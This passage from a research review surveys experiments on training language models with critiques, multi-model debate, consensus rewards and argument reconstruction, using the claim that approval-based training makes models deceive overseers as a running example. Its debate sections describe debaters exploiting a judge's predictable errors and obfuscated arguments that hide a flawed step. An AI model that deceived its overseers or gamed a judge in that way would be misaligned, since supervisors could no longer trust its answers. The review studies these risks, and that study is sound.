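Unlike the counts of behaviours, this experiment shows cause and effect, but the sample texts suggest that the push helps simply by making the model try more combinations. Without it, the model writes a short paragraph and commits to a wrong equation, whereas with it the model works through a long series of combinations until one fits. Persistence helps in Countdown because a player can check each attempt immediately. Someone reconsidering whether overseers can catch deceit has no such check to show when to stop. The effect was also much smaller for conversational components in general. Randomly chosen ones improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than randomly chosen components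 with little connection to conversation.

All the trained models in this study had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A frontier model can already recover from a failed attempt, so it may gain much less from the same warm-up.

### Learning to criticise answers

An objection in a thread is closer to a critique than to a cooperative chat about sums. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to criticise answers instead of imitating them. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a question x and its answer y maximises log p(y | x). In critique fine-tuning, the model reads the question and an existing answer, and learns to reproduce a critique c, so training maximises

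log p(c | x, y).

This is like training only on the replies in a thread, except that at test time the model has to solve a standalone question.

The team took 50,000 questions and answers from a collection of educational and quiz website material, about two thirds of it mathematics. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote a critique of each answer. It marked about 56% of the answers as correct, so the training text contains a lot of approval as well as criticism.

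One question asks how mitosis, a form of cell division, helps maintain life in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The answer lists growth, tissue repair, the replacement of old cells, and reproduction, and states that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. In its critique, GPT-4o approves most of this, objects that meiosis, a different process, produces eggs and sperm, and concludes that the answer is wrong. A model trained on this example learns to write that critique, including the part about what was right.

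Wang and colleagues present this as a successful critique, but it overcorrects. The question was about eukaryotes in general. Meiosis produces eggs and sperm in most animals, but plants make theirs by mitosis, from cells that meiosis produced earlier.

The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All the trained models learned from 50,000 examples.

| Base model | Before training | Imitating the original answers | Imitating answers GPT-4o approved | Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | Critique fine-tuning |
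|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critique fine-tuning beat the best kind of imitation by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, which the paper rounds to a range of 4 to 10. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so the team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on short critiques. The model still scored 55.2, compared with 50.4 when it imitated GPT-4o's answers. Who wrote the criticized answers made little difference, and the model scored 55.1 when trained on critiques of its own.

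Many of these critiques put an error next to its correction, as do the refutation texts that help human readers. That may be why flawed answers became useful once each had a critique attached, even though imitating those answers had made all three models worse. But when the team mixed the critiques with 50,000 high-quality solutions from another source, the score fell from 57.1 to 54.8, so a developer can't assume that a mixture of essays and threads will teach more than threads alone.

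### How much did the teacher contribute?

GPT-4o was much stronger than the models it taught, so some of the benefit came from its knowledge and not from the critique format. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replacing the original answers with GPT-4o's own raised the score by about 15 points, and replacing those with GPT-4o's critiques added nearly 7 more. As a rough estimate, then, the stronger teacher accounts for most of the total gain, but critiques still taught more than answers from the same teacher.

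Critique fine-tuning with a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, scored 52.0. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 40.4 for imitating answers that GPT-4o had approved, but imitating GPT-4o's own answers scored 50.4, only 1.6 points below critique fine-tuning. A like-for-like comparison would need a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers.

For contested claims, it would be especially useful to know whether training on critiques makes a model a better critic, and the evidence on this is discouraging. The training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at solving problems but did not make it a reliable judge of its own work. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the trained model scored 78.8% when it simply answered. When it also checked its solution and tried again if it found a mistake, it scored 77.2% with the check in the same response and 77.9% with the check as a separate step, all at the same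 level of randomness. One problem was to count the possible pairs of a bowl and a glass, given four of each. The answer is 16, but the model approved a solution that gave 1 and, on another attempt, rejected a solution that gave 16.

Weak evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond mathematics. The same model scored 6.49 out of ten on MT-Bench, where a language model grades responses to open-ended requests, and the best imitation version scored 5.41. But MT-Bench tests general helpfulness, and a model could do well on it without being any better at weighing objections.

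### Models that criticise themselves

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tried critique training without a stronger teacher. They used models that already write long chains of reasoning, and were concerned that much of the checking in those chains is superficial. Each model answered mathematics problems, then critiqued each of its answers. The team kept only the critiques that correctly judged an answer right or wrong, according to the known answer, and trained the model on those.

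The control was self-distillation, in which the same model trained on an equal number of its own correct answers. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark.

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
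| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Training on critiques beat training on correct answers for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller models hardly improved on their starting scores. These gains are much smaller than those from critique fine-tuning with GPT-4o, which is consistent with the teacher supplying much of the benefit there. But the models also differed, and those that already check their own work may have less to learn from critiques.

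The team also reports that the models' reflections became more effective. Their measure counts words that signal reflection and takes the share that occur in responses with a correct final answer:

effective reflection ratio = Σ (accuracyᵢ × reflectionsᵢ) / Σ reflectionsᵢ.

This doesn't show whether any particular reflection helped. If a model reflects equally often in right and wrong responses, the ratio equals its accuracy and rises whenever the model gets more answers right, for whatever reason.

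Reinforcement learning then raised the 7B model's score from 61.7 to 65.1 and DeepScaleR's from 47.3 to 50.7. This stage again relied on a stronger model, GPT-4o, which scored the reasoning from 0 to 10 on whether its reflections were truthful, constructive, specific, thorough and informative. People would also want most of these qualities in an objection to an alignment claim, and a judge can rate them without an answer key. But the team describes combining this score with a reward for correct final answers as essential, because it steers the model away from superficial critiques, and contested claims have no agreed answers on which to base that reward.

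### Training on a judge's verdict

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used structured debate to produce training text. They selected questions about pictures on which two models that can process images gave different answers. Each model defended its answer for two rounds before a judge, a language model that could not see the picture and had only the debaters' descriptions. The debaters had not been trained to debate, unlike models that researchers reward for winning debates.

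The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In this study, the consultant defended the answer it had given, and the judge asked it probing questions. The judge was right about 59% of the time after debates and 53% after consultancies, averaged over the four models that took part.

Adhikari and Lapata then extracted the judge's reasoning and trained two models to reproduce it from the picture and the question. They tested each model on a benchmark they had not used to train it. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

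| Model | Before training | After training on consultancies | After training on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 63.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

Debate did better although it supplied half as many examples (8,659 compared with 17,318). The training used no answer key, so this study is more relevant to contested claims than the others so far.

However, the two sets of examples also differed in accuracy. Consultants often persuaded the judge of wrong answers. The team also ran a separate consultancy with each of the two disagreeing models, so the judge could accept opposite answers in the two consultancies and both would go into the training set, whereas a debate produced a single verdict. The models may have learned more from debates because the verdicts were more accurate and consistent, whether or not the reasoning responded to an opponent.

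The models also weren't trained on the debates. They were trained on text in which one author weighs both sides and reaches a conclusion, which is closer to a two-sided essay than to a thread. If anything, the result suggests that disagreement can help produce good essays.

One of the three benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so whenever two models disagreed on it, exactly one of them was right. But in the running example, the objection about later checks is only partly right, so a judge who had to pick a winner would leave out the partial concession.

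### Rewarding agreement

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, also did without an answer key. Several models, usually three, answer a question and then read and criticise one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. If they still disagree, the majority answer stands. A single model then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = 2 × [same answer as the group] + 0.5 × [correct format] + 0.5 × e^(−length/120),

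where each bracket is 1 or 0 and length is in tokens. In other words, the model earns most of its reward by agreeing with the group.

At first the debates helped little. The models often abandoned a correct answer because another model sounded confident, or preferred whichever explanation was longer. The team changed the instructions so that each model had to say why its own answer might be wrong, criticise two others, and add a new reasoning step if it changed its mind. On GSM-Plus, a set of difficult school mathematics problems, this reduced how often models switched to a wrong answer without giving a new reason, from 28% to 13%. LMCA's human raters followed a similar rule in their discussions.

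After one round of training, six models improved on GSM-Plus by an average of 8.9 points. They also scored 2.4 points higher than the three-model debates they had learned from, with only one model running instead of three. Training on an easier set of problems also raised scores on a science test by an average of 2.5 points. A second round of training added little, and small models lost some of their gains.

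The comparisons within the study raise doubts about how much the disagreement contributed. These are accuracies on GSM-Plus.

| Model | Before training | Imitating the debates' answers | Rewarded, only questions that led to debate | Rewarded, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 47.3% | 51.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61.8% | 58.3% | 62.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.6% | 67.9% | 72.5% | 74.7% |

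Supervised fine-tuning on the debates' answers made two of the three models worse. Models did better when training included questions on which everyone had agreed from the start. The larger training set may explain this improvement, but it still shows that a model can gain from examples without disagreement. Isolating the effect of debate would require training another model to match the majority among independently written answers.

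Srivastava and colleagues also removed the debate from the text before training. They kept only reasoning steps that at least two models had used or that introduced a new manipulation of symbols. In the running example, this rule would probably delete the objection from simplicity, because only one person makes it. The researchers acknowledge that they studied mainly structured problems and that the method's value for open-ended tasks is unknown.

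### What a known answer supplies

Three of these studies used a source of answers that was always or usually correct to choose the training text. Kim and colleagues kept only dialogues and monologues that reached a correct equation. Wang, Song and colleagues discarded critiques with the wrong verdict. In critique fine-tuning, GPT-4o judged which answers were wrong, and its judgement was good enough because it could solve most of the problems itself. Nobody could filter critiques of the running example's opening claim this way without first knowing whether the claim is wrong.

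The two studies without an answer key relied on agreement or persuasion instead, and these worked because they tended to point towards the truth. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time, so training a model to agree with it improves the model. If p is 0.4, the majority is right only 35% of the time, and the same training makes the model worse. Agreement is even better evidence in arithmetic, because there are many possible wrong answers and models that make different mistakes rarely give the same one.

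For a contested claim, nobody knows p, and the models' answers aren't independent if they learned from the same text. Three copies of a model trained on a forum where most people expect AI to deceive its overseers will probably agree that it will, whether or not that is true. A reward for matching the group would then increase the model's confidence without making it more accurate. It might also remove the minority objections that make a thread useful.

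Known answers also make it easier to notice when training has failed. Qwen-2.5-7B became 2.4 points less accurate on an easier set of problems after debate training, and Srivastava and colleagues could see this at once and look for the cause. A similar decline in a model's judgement about deceptive AI might go unnoticed.

Finally, a known answer can stop a chain of mistaken corrections. Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about a fifth of them. In one of the faulty critiques they print, GPT-4o approves a wrong solution to

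43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0.

They then supply a correction, (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, which is also wrong because it repeats an arithmetic error from the original solution. Multiplying the equation by 5 and applying the quadratic formula gives (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The solution, the critique and the critique of the critique are therefore all mistaken, and any reader who remembers the formula can confirm this in a minute. In a thread about alignment, a fourth message correcting the first three would be another opinion, because readers would have no such formula to check it against.

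Expert ratings like those in LMCA could partly replace known answers as a way to filter critiques. Filtering by ratings would even have an advantage over filtering by verdict, because it could keep good arguments on both sides. The objection from simplicity and the reply about overseers' regular errors could both pass, whereas a filter based on the correct answer would tend to discard whichever side was wrong. But the training would then depend on the raters' judgement, and none of these five studies tested whether dialogues or critiques still teach more than model solutions when a developer has only that judgement to rely on.

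## Does training on the structure of arguments carry over to new arguments?

A computer can check whether a contested claim follows from the premises offered for it, even though nobody can look up whether the claim is true. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used such checks to produce training text in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*. They taught models to reconstruct arguments by rewriting them as a list of premises and a conclusion, including the premises left unstated. People in threads often do part of this when they object to something the first writer took for granted.

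### From prose to premises

The paper's worked example is an argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being, and the morning-after pill makes the comparison even closer. The team's software, GAAR, processes arguments like this in a loop.

1. A language model looks for fallacies. Here it reports a false equivalence.
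2. The model drafts the premises and the conclusion. The first draft includes an unstated general rule: if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being, and we allow one, we should allow the other.
3. The model translates the draft into formal logic, and a logic solver checks that the conclusion follows. The solver also prunes any premise that no proof needs, which removes the one about the morning-after pill.
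4. The model translates the result back into English and judges whether it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. It rejects the first draft, partly because the general rule would also cover abstinence.
5. The model tries again with a premise about contraception and abortion only, and this version passes.

The logic check is easier to pass than it sounds. When an argument isn't deductive, GAAR adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which makes any argument valid. The running example would come out roughly like this:

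- Overseers make systematic errors when they rate a model's work.
- Developers reward the model for high ratings.
- A capable model can recognise when a falsehood will be rated higher than the truth.
- If all of this is true, training on human approval will lead a capable model to deceive its overseers.

The conclusion now follows from the premises, but nearly all of the dispute is about the last premise. Both the objection that honesty is simpler to learn and the objection about later checks challenge it. The reconstruction shows a critic which premise to challenge, but the solver can't determine whether that premise is true.

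Most of the difficulty is therefore in representing the argument faithfully, and a language model judges how faithful the reconstructions are. A human expert agreed with 89.2% of its decisions in a sample of 120 comparisons. Even an approved reconstruction can lose something a critic might want to know, such as the fact that the writer of the abortion argument offered the morning-after pill as an especially close case.

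### Texts, prose analyses and reconstructions

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3,175 arguments from sources such as a debating handbook, a *New York Times* column and other language models. The resulting dataset, Arguinas, mostly covers public topics such as economics, politics and law. The average argument has 269 words and about eight premises, roughly 41% of them unstated.

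The main experiment had two stages. Copies of two Qwen3 base models trained first on the reconstructions, leaving out the deliberately fallacious arguments, and then on the training data for one of seven tests. Other copies trained first on the argument texts alone or on ordinary prose analyses of them, or skipped the first stage. All copies trained for the same total number of steps. Each table cell gives the 4-billion-parameter model's score, then the 8-billion-parameter model's.

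| Test | No first stage | Argument texts alone | Prose analyses | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument is better (WebisArgQuality20) | 39.4 / 35.0 | 41.1 / 35.3 | 34.8 / 33.4 | 41.0 / 37.8 |
| Which argument is more convincing, and why (UKPConvArg2) | 92.4 / 92.5 | 92.5 / 92.6 | 91.2 / 89.0 | 92.8 / 92.9 |
| Persuasiveness on ChangeMyView (WebisCMV20) | 53.8 / 53.3 | 55.5 / 50.6 | 50.0 / 51.5 | 56.0 / 56.7 |
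| Whether a conclusion adds anything new (ArgsNovel) | 52.0 / 53.1 | 49.9 / 46.4 | 49.2 / 46.4 | 52.5 / 53.4 |
| Finding the unstated premise (ArgRC) | 86.5 / 91.7 | 88.3 / 88.6 | 90.2 / 89.9 | 90.8 / 92.6 |
| Whether a legal argument is correct (LegalArg) | 47.2 / 54.7 | 48.6 / 57.9 | 51.7 / 56.4 | 58.5 / 62.9 |
| Logic questions about a passage (ReClor) | 74.1 / 84.5 | 78.3 / 83.7 | 74.3 / 84.3 | 79.0 / 85.4 |
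| Average | 63.6 / 66.4 | 64.9 / 65.0 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 67.2 / 68.8 |

Training on reconstructions gave the best average for both models. For the smaller model, though, training on the texts alone came within a point of that on four of the seven tests, so some of its gain probably came from training on arguments of any kind. The larger model got worse on average after training on the texts alone. Prose analyses gave the lowest average for both models, which suggests that commentary on an argument isn't enough by itself.

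The comparison with prose analyses varied the teacher model as well as the format. An open Qwen model wrote the analyses, while Claude wrote the reconstructions with feedback from the checks. When Ryu and colleagues trained on reconstructions that the Qwen model had written without those checks, the gains were smaller than with Arguinas, so the format doesn't explain the whole advantage.

The largest gain was on legal arguments, in a test with only 98 questions. For the smaller model, this gain was 11.3 points (95% interval 3.9 to 18.3). Five of that model's seven gains were statistically significant, but the significance tests compared using reconstructions against having no first stage, not against using the texts alone.

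Reconstruction also reduced the amount of test-specific training needed. On the logic questions, the larger model did about as well with reconstruction and 10% of the training data as it did without it on 25% or 50%.

Ryu and colleagues then trained two instruction-following models on Arguinas and tested them without a second stage. This setup is closer to what a developer would want from general training on arguments. Most scores rose, one of them from 22.4 to 33.8. The next table lists every case in both experiments where Arguinas did not give the best score.

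| Model | Test | Best alternative | Arguinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | WebisArgQuality20 | 41.08 (texts alone) | 41.01 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | WebisArgQuality20 | 38.96 (EntailmentBank) | 37.77 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LegalArg | 65.42 (untrained) | 61.75 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | ReClor | 81.30 (untrained) | 81.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ArgsNovel | 49.72 (untrained) | 47.52 |

Training first on EntailmentBank, an older set of simpler reconstructions based on question-answering data, helped the larger base model on that one quality test. On five of the other six tests, the model did worse than it did without a first stage. Explicit structure therefore doesn't reliably help when the training arguments are unlike those in the test.

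After training, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote logically valid reconstructions 95% of the time, compared with 26% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. But when the judge found one reconstruction more faithful than the other, it chose the ordinary model's 64% of the time. The trained model seems to have learned to write valid arguments better than it learned to read carefully. That would matter on LMCA, where a critique gets little credit for refuting a claim that isn't in the position.

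### Which arguments helped, and what forums contain

To find out which parts of Arguinas were useful, the team trained the larger base model on subsets of equal size and tested it on four of the seven tasks. Human-written arguments helped most, and replacing them with model-written ones lowered the results. An even mixture was nearly as good as human writing alone. The comparison may not separate human and model writing cleanly, because the paper's figure of 42.8% human-written arguments is correct only if it counts every item from a collection that Claude partly wrote.

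Results were worse when about 9% of the training arguments contained fallacies, and also when the arguments had at least 290 words or at least nine premises. Ryu and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which mostly avoid fallacies and in which only about 11% of the arguments are long. If they are right, training on long arguments might still help a model judge a long essay like Cotra's.

Forum threads contain many long arguments and many fallacies. Length is the easier problem, since most LessWrong comments are short and a developer can treat the long opening post as context. Fallacies are harder to deal with, and the ones in this experiment were unusual. GPT-5.2 deliberately inserted them into arguments that other models had written, and the model in training learned to restate the faulty reasoning without comment. In one example, the writer argues that cultures would disagree about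 morality if there were no moral absolutes, that cultures do disagree, and that there are therefore no moral absolutes. The reconstruction lists these steps and the conclusion, but gives the model no indication that the conclusion doesn't follow.

In a thread, the next message might point out the fallacy, and in critique fine-tuning, flawed answers became useful once each had a critique attached. The Arguinas result is therefore a reason to avoid training on fallacies that nobody answers. It is much weaker evidence against training on a fallacy followed by a good rebuttal, which may be some of the more useful material in a forum.

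Filtering out fallacies automatically would be risky on contested subjects. GAAR's fallacy detector labeled the abortion argument a false equivalence, but the two sides disagree about whether abortion and contraception are morally equivalent. A developer who deleted every argument with such a label would often delete one side's case. An argument that compares a model trained on approval with an employee who flatters the boss could be labeled and deleted in the same way.

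### From known tasks to new ones

Other researchers have trained models on many small argument tasks, such as labelling a sentence as a claim or deciding whether one statement attacks another. *ArgInstruct* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2025) provides written instructions for 105 tasks from 30 datasets, with 21 of the tasks, from nine datasets, held back for testing. Llama-3-70B generated another 52,445 tasks. In a manual check of 200 of these, only 62.5% had an acceptable answer.

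Gemma-2-9B, after general instruction training, had an F1 score of 0.50 on the held-back classification tasks. Further training on the human-annotated tasks raised this to 0.63, while the generated tasks raised it only to 0.52 and a mixture of the two raised it to 0.65. These results fit the finding from Arguinas that human material is more useful, and they are good evidence of transfer to new datasets. They are weaker evidence of transfer to new skills, because the model was trained to label relations in other texts before it was tested on labelling them in student essays.

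Even then, the trained model scored 0.47 at detecting relations in the essays, compared with 0.84 for a model built for that task. It did worst on numerical ratings, where its average error was 1.9 times the error from always guessing the mean. Every other model in the comparison also did worse than guessing the mean. LMCA also uses numerical ratings, so a model could get better at labelling arguments and still do badly on LMCA.

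Savingy and Yun (2025) show more clearly in *AMELIA* how narrow the learning can be. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on about 4,000 examples of one of eight tasks, and tested every copy on all eight. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for three of the tasks.

| Task | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained on this task | Trained on one of the other seven | Trained on all eight |
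|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, support or no relation | 36.0 | 87.2 | 26.9–38.6 | 88.3 |
| Rating an argument's quality | 31.8 | 69.5 | 20.4–41.9 | 69.8 |
| For or against the topic | 80.0 | 94.6 | 60.4–76.0 | 95.8 |

Training on a task greatly improved performance on that task, and a single model could learn all eight without losing much on any of them. But training on one task barely helped with another. For example, a model trained to spot claims was about as poor at recognising attacks as the untrained model. The high scores in the third column also come from the same datasets as the training examples, so they don't measure how well the models would label relations in an unfamiliar forum.

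*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), which combines 46 tasks from 33 datasets, provides the most direct test of transfer. The team chose five target tasks and, for each one, trained eight open models on the remaining tasks. The models' average scores across the five targets ranged from 0.450 to 0.569, compared with 0.550 to 0.639 for models trained on the targets themselves. GPT-4.1 scored 0.569 without any training on the benchmark. The study doesn't report the open models' scores on this set of targets before this training, so it's unclear how much the other tasks helped, if at all.

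Mistral-22b, the best of the open models, was also trained in two stages, in an experiment like the one with Arguinas. The first stage used a group of related tasks, such as those about argument quality, and the second used the target task. The last column gives the best result from any group.

| Target task | Trained on the target | Trained on the other tasks | Trained on a related group, then the target |
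|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the argumentative parts of a text | 0.270 | 0.167 | 0.194 |
| Judging whether two arguments are similar | 0.636 | 0.468 | 0.598 |
| Rating an argument | 0.554 | 0.529 | 0.552 |
| Detecting personal attacks | 0.912 | 0.890 | 0.909 |
| Writing a counterargument | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.803 |

Adding the first stage lowered every score in the last column compared with training on the target alone, whereas reconstruction usually raised scores on later tasks. This may be because a label such as "attack" gives the model very little to learn from, while a reconstruction makes it write out the reasoning. But the two studies also used different models, training methods and tests, so this is only a guess. Training the same model on labels and on reconstructions of the same arguments could test this explanation.

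Counterargument writing is the task most relevant to threads, and the automatic score understates the difference on this task. The score measures how close a reply is in meaning to a human one, and it fell by only 0.034 when Mistral-22b was trained on the other tasks. Three people also rated how well the model's replies countered 50 arguments from ChangeMyView, and their average rating fell from 3.49 to 2.81 out of 5.

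In an earlier experiment, Roush and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on OpenDebateEvidence, a collection of competitive debaters' evidence, to write the debater's one-line summary of each piece. After a million examples, its word overlap with the real summaries (ROUGE-1) rose from 25.4 to 32.2. Its score for summarizing US bills also rose, from 42.4 to 48.2, so some of the improvement carried over to another kind of text. With a smaller training set, both scores rose by only 0.3. But the task didn't require judging whether the evidence supported the summary or anticipating an opponent's reply.

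### Tests that need a reply

Almost all the tests so far can be passed without following an exchange. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) comes closer to testing this because it uses peer reviews and the reviewed authors' replies, along with research papers and grant proposals. In three of its seven tasks, the model has to decide whether a sentence in a reply agrees with the reviewer, write a rebuttal to a review, or summarise the reviews and rebuttals in a verdict on the paper.

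The next table sorts examples of the tests in all six studies by what a model must read or write.

| Study | One argument or document | Two texts, neither a reply to the other | An argument and a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | Legal arguments; logic questions | Choosing the better argument | None |
| Stahl and colleagues | Quality ratings; finding claims | Whether two arguments take the same side | Agreement between forum posts; counterarguments |
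| Savingy and Yun | Quality, fallacies, stance | A claim and possible evidence for it | Some attack and support labels, from political debates |
| Ajjour and colleagues (target tasks) | Ratings; personal attacks | Similarity | Writing a counterargument |
| Roush and colleagues | Summaries | None | None |
| Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona | Finding claims | A claim and possible evidence for it | Stance of a reply; rebuttals; verdicts |

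Even in the last column, most tests stop after one reply. Only the verdicts on papers require a model to consider an objection and its answer together and then reach a conclusion, as a reader of the running example must.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters in two steps. They first gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct answer to each training example, had it write a short justification, and trained the Llama models to reproduce the answer and justification. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, as well as reasoning that was consistent and drew on the source text.

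The results look impressive for judging whether a reply agrees, disagrees or doesn't argue at all. Without special training, OpenAI's o3 was right 49.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 32.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The trained 3-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of about 65%, compared with 53% for o3. In a separate test on the smaller model, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 19.5% after the first training step and to 51.5% after the second. When the training left out the written reasoning, accuracy after the second step was only 20.0%.

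One training example suggests that the labels are part of the difficulty. A reviewer worries that the training and test data may overlap, and asks how the authors built a figure. The sentence from the authors' answer says that every valid output is still valid after rotation, scaling and translation. It is labeled as agreeing with the reviewer. The authors may agree elsewhere in their answer, but these two passages don't show it. Gemini still had to justify the label, and the small models learned from such justifications. If many examples are like this, o3's low score partly reflects missing context, and the trained models may have learned patterns specific to the dataset more than how to follow an exchange.

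Some of the other scores also call for caution. The trained models exceeded 0.9 F1 at finding claims in grant proposals, but the printed training prompt for that task includes the correct answer. The paper also says that its models generalise to an unseen setting, but the first training step included the task used there, answering questions about research papers.

Training raised the similarity score between the 3-billion-parameter model's rebuttals and the authors' own from 0.126 to 0.850, which shows that the model learned what a rebuttal looks like. In the printed example, the authors thank the reviewer, accept that their introduction is unclear and promise to revise it, a reply that would suit many reviews. The smaller model's rebuttals were about as close to the originals whether or not its first training step included reasoning, so a polite template may be enough to score well. A model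 that learned this template might also concede to bad objections.

The verdicts on papers improved in the first step and then stopped improving. They could help show whether the model keeps track of answered objections, since a reviewer's complaint should count for less once the authors have dealt with it. One could test this by training a second model on the same reviews with the rebuttals removed. If its verdicts were just as good, the first model probably wasn't using the authors' answers.

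## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for arguing well?

A model that copies other people's rebuttals may learn only what a rebuttal sounds like. In reinforcement learning, developers can instead reward an argument for its effect, such as persuading a judge. They don't need to know the correct answer to do this, so it could in principle work for contested claims. But the model will learn to reason well only if good reasoning is the easiest way to persuade.

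### Why an opponent might make honesty pay

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training a model against an opponent so that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information, and the other copy loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a debater who lies will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training will favour honesty.

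Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. This exchange is one path through a much larger tree of everything relevant to the choice. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path can represent the whole tree if both debaters always make their strongest move. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game.

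In theory, a debate can settle questions far beyond the judge's ability. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers are below a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

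The claim that training on human approval leads to deception is harder to divide into separate questions. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate explores one. A debate about later checks would leave out the objection that honesty is simpler to learn, but a reader needs to weigh both. Debaters also lose if they switch arguments, which the researchers describe as unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other. The format discourages partial concessions like the one in the running example. A debater would do better to defend the narrower claim from the start or never concede, so its transcripts would contain no concessions to learn from.

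The hope also depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw. If a proof is thousands of pages long, the opponent can name the first faulty lemma and narrow the debate to one inference that the judge can check. But an argument may be so tangled that the opponent is sure it contains a mistake and still can't point to it. In 2020, Beth Barnes described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater could use two hundred plausible steps about how training shapes a network to defend the view that honesty will win out, and the judge and the opponent might both miss the faulty one. Theorists proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to reduce this risk, but the training experiments below use simpler formats.

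### The judge and the debater

Some experiments measure whether judges reach better verdicts after reading a debate, and others measure whether training improves the debater's own answers. This report is about what training does to a model's reasoning, so its question concerns the debater. Better verdicts show that a debate gave the judge useful information, but a judge can benefit from that information without learning anything lasting.

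The original proposal was also meant to improve the debater, which can answer questions without a debate after training. The judge's accuracy still matters indirectly, because the judge's verdicts supply the reward. If the judge makes predictable errors, the debater will learn to exploit them.

### Training a model to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted.

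The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B that first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then practised against themselves. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. For each speech, the team estimated how confident the judge would be in that debater's side at the end of the debate. Training made the model more likely to produce the speech with the higher estimate. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

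Training raised the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. When the team instead trained a model for consultancy, where it had no opponent, the model also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

The next table shows why debates helped. In the two middle rows, the judge gets arguments for both answers from consultants who never see each other's speeches.

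| Format | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Arnesen and colleagues found that debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, but 7 of those came from hearing both sides, without any replies. Debates with one speech each, in which nobody could reply, were about as informative as debates with two. In a printed sample, both debaters open their second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, but the researchers found little evidence that such refutations affected the verdict.

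The study shows that the debaters learned a useful skill, finding evidence for an assigned side. Their speeches came to contain 96% more quoted words, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over to a judge they had not trained with, much more than the consultants' did. But the training rewarded a debater just as much for defending the wrong answer, and the study doesn't report whether the debaters became better at answering the questions.

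### What judges gain from a debate

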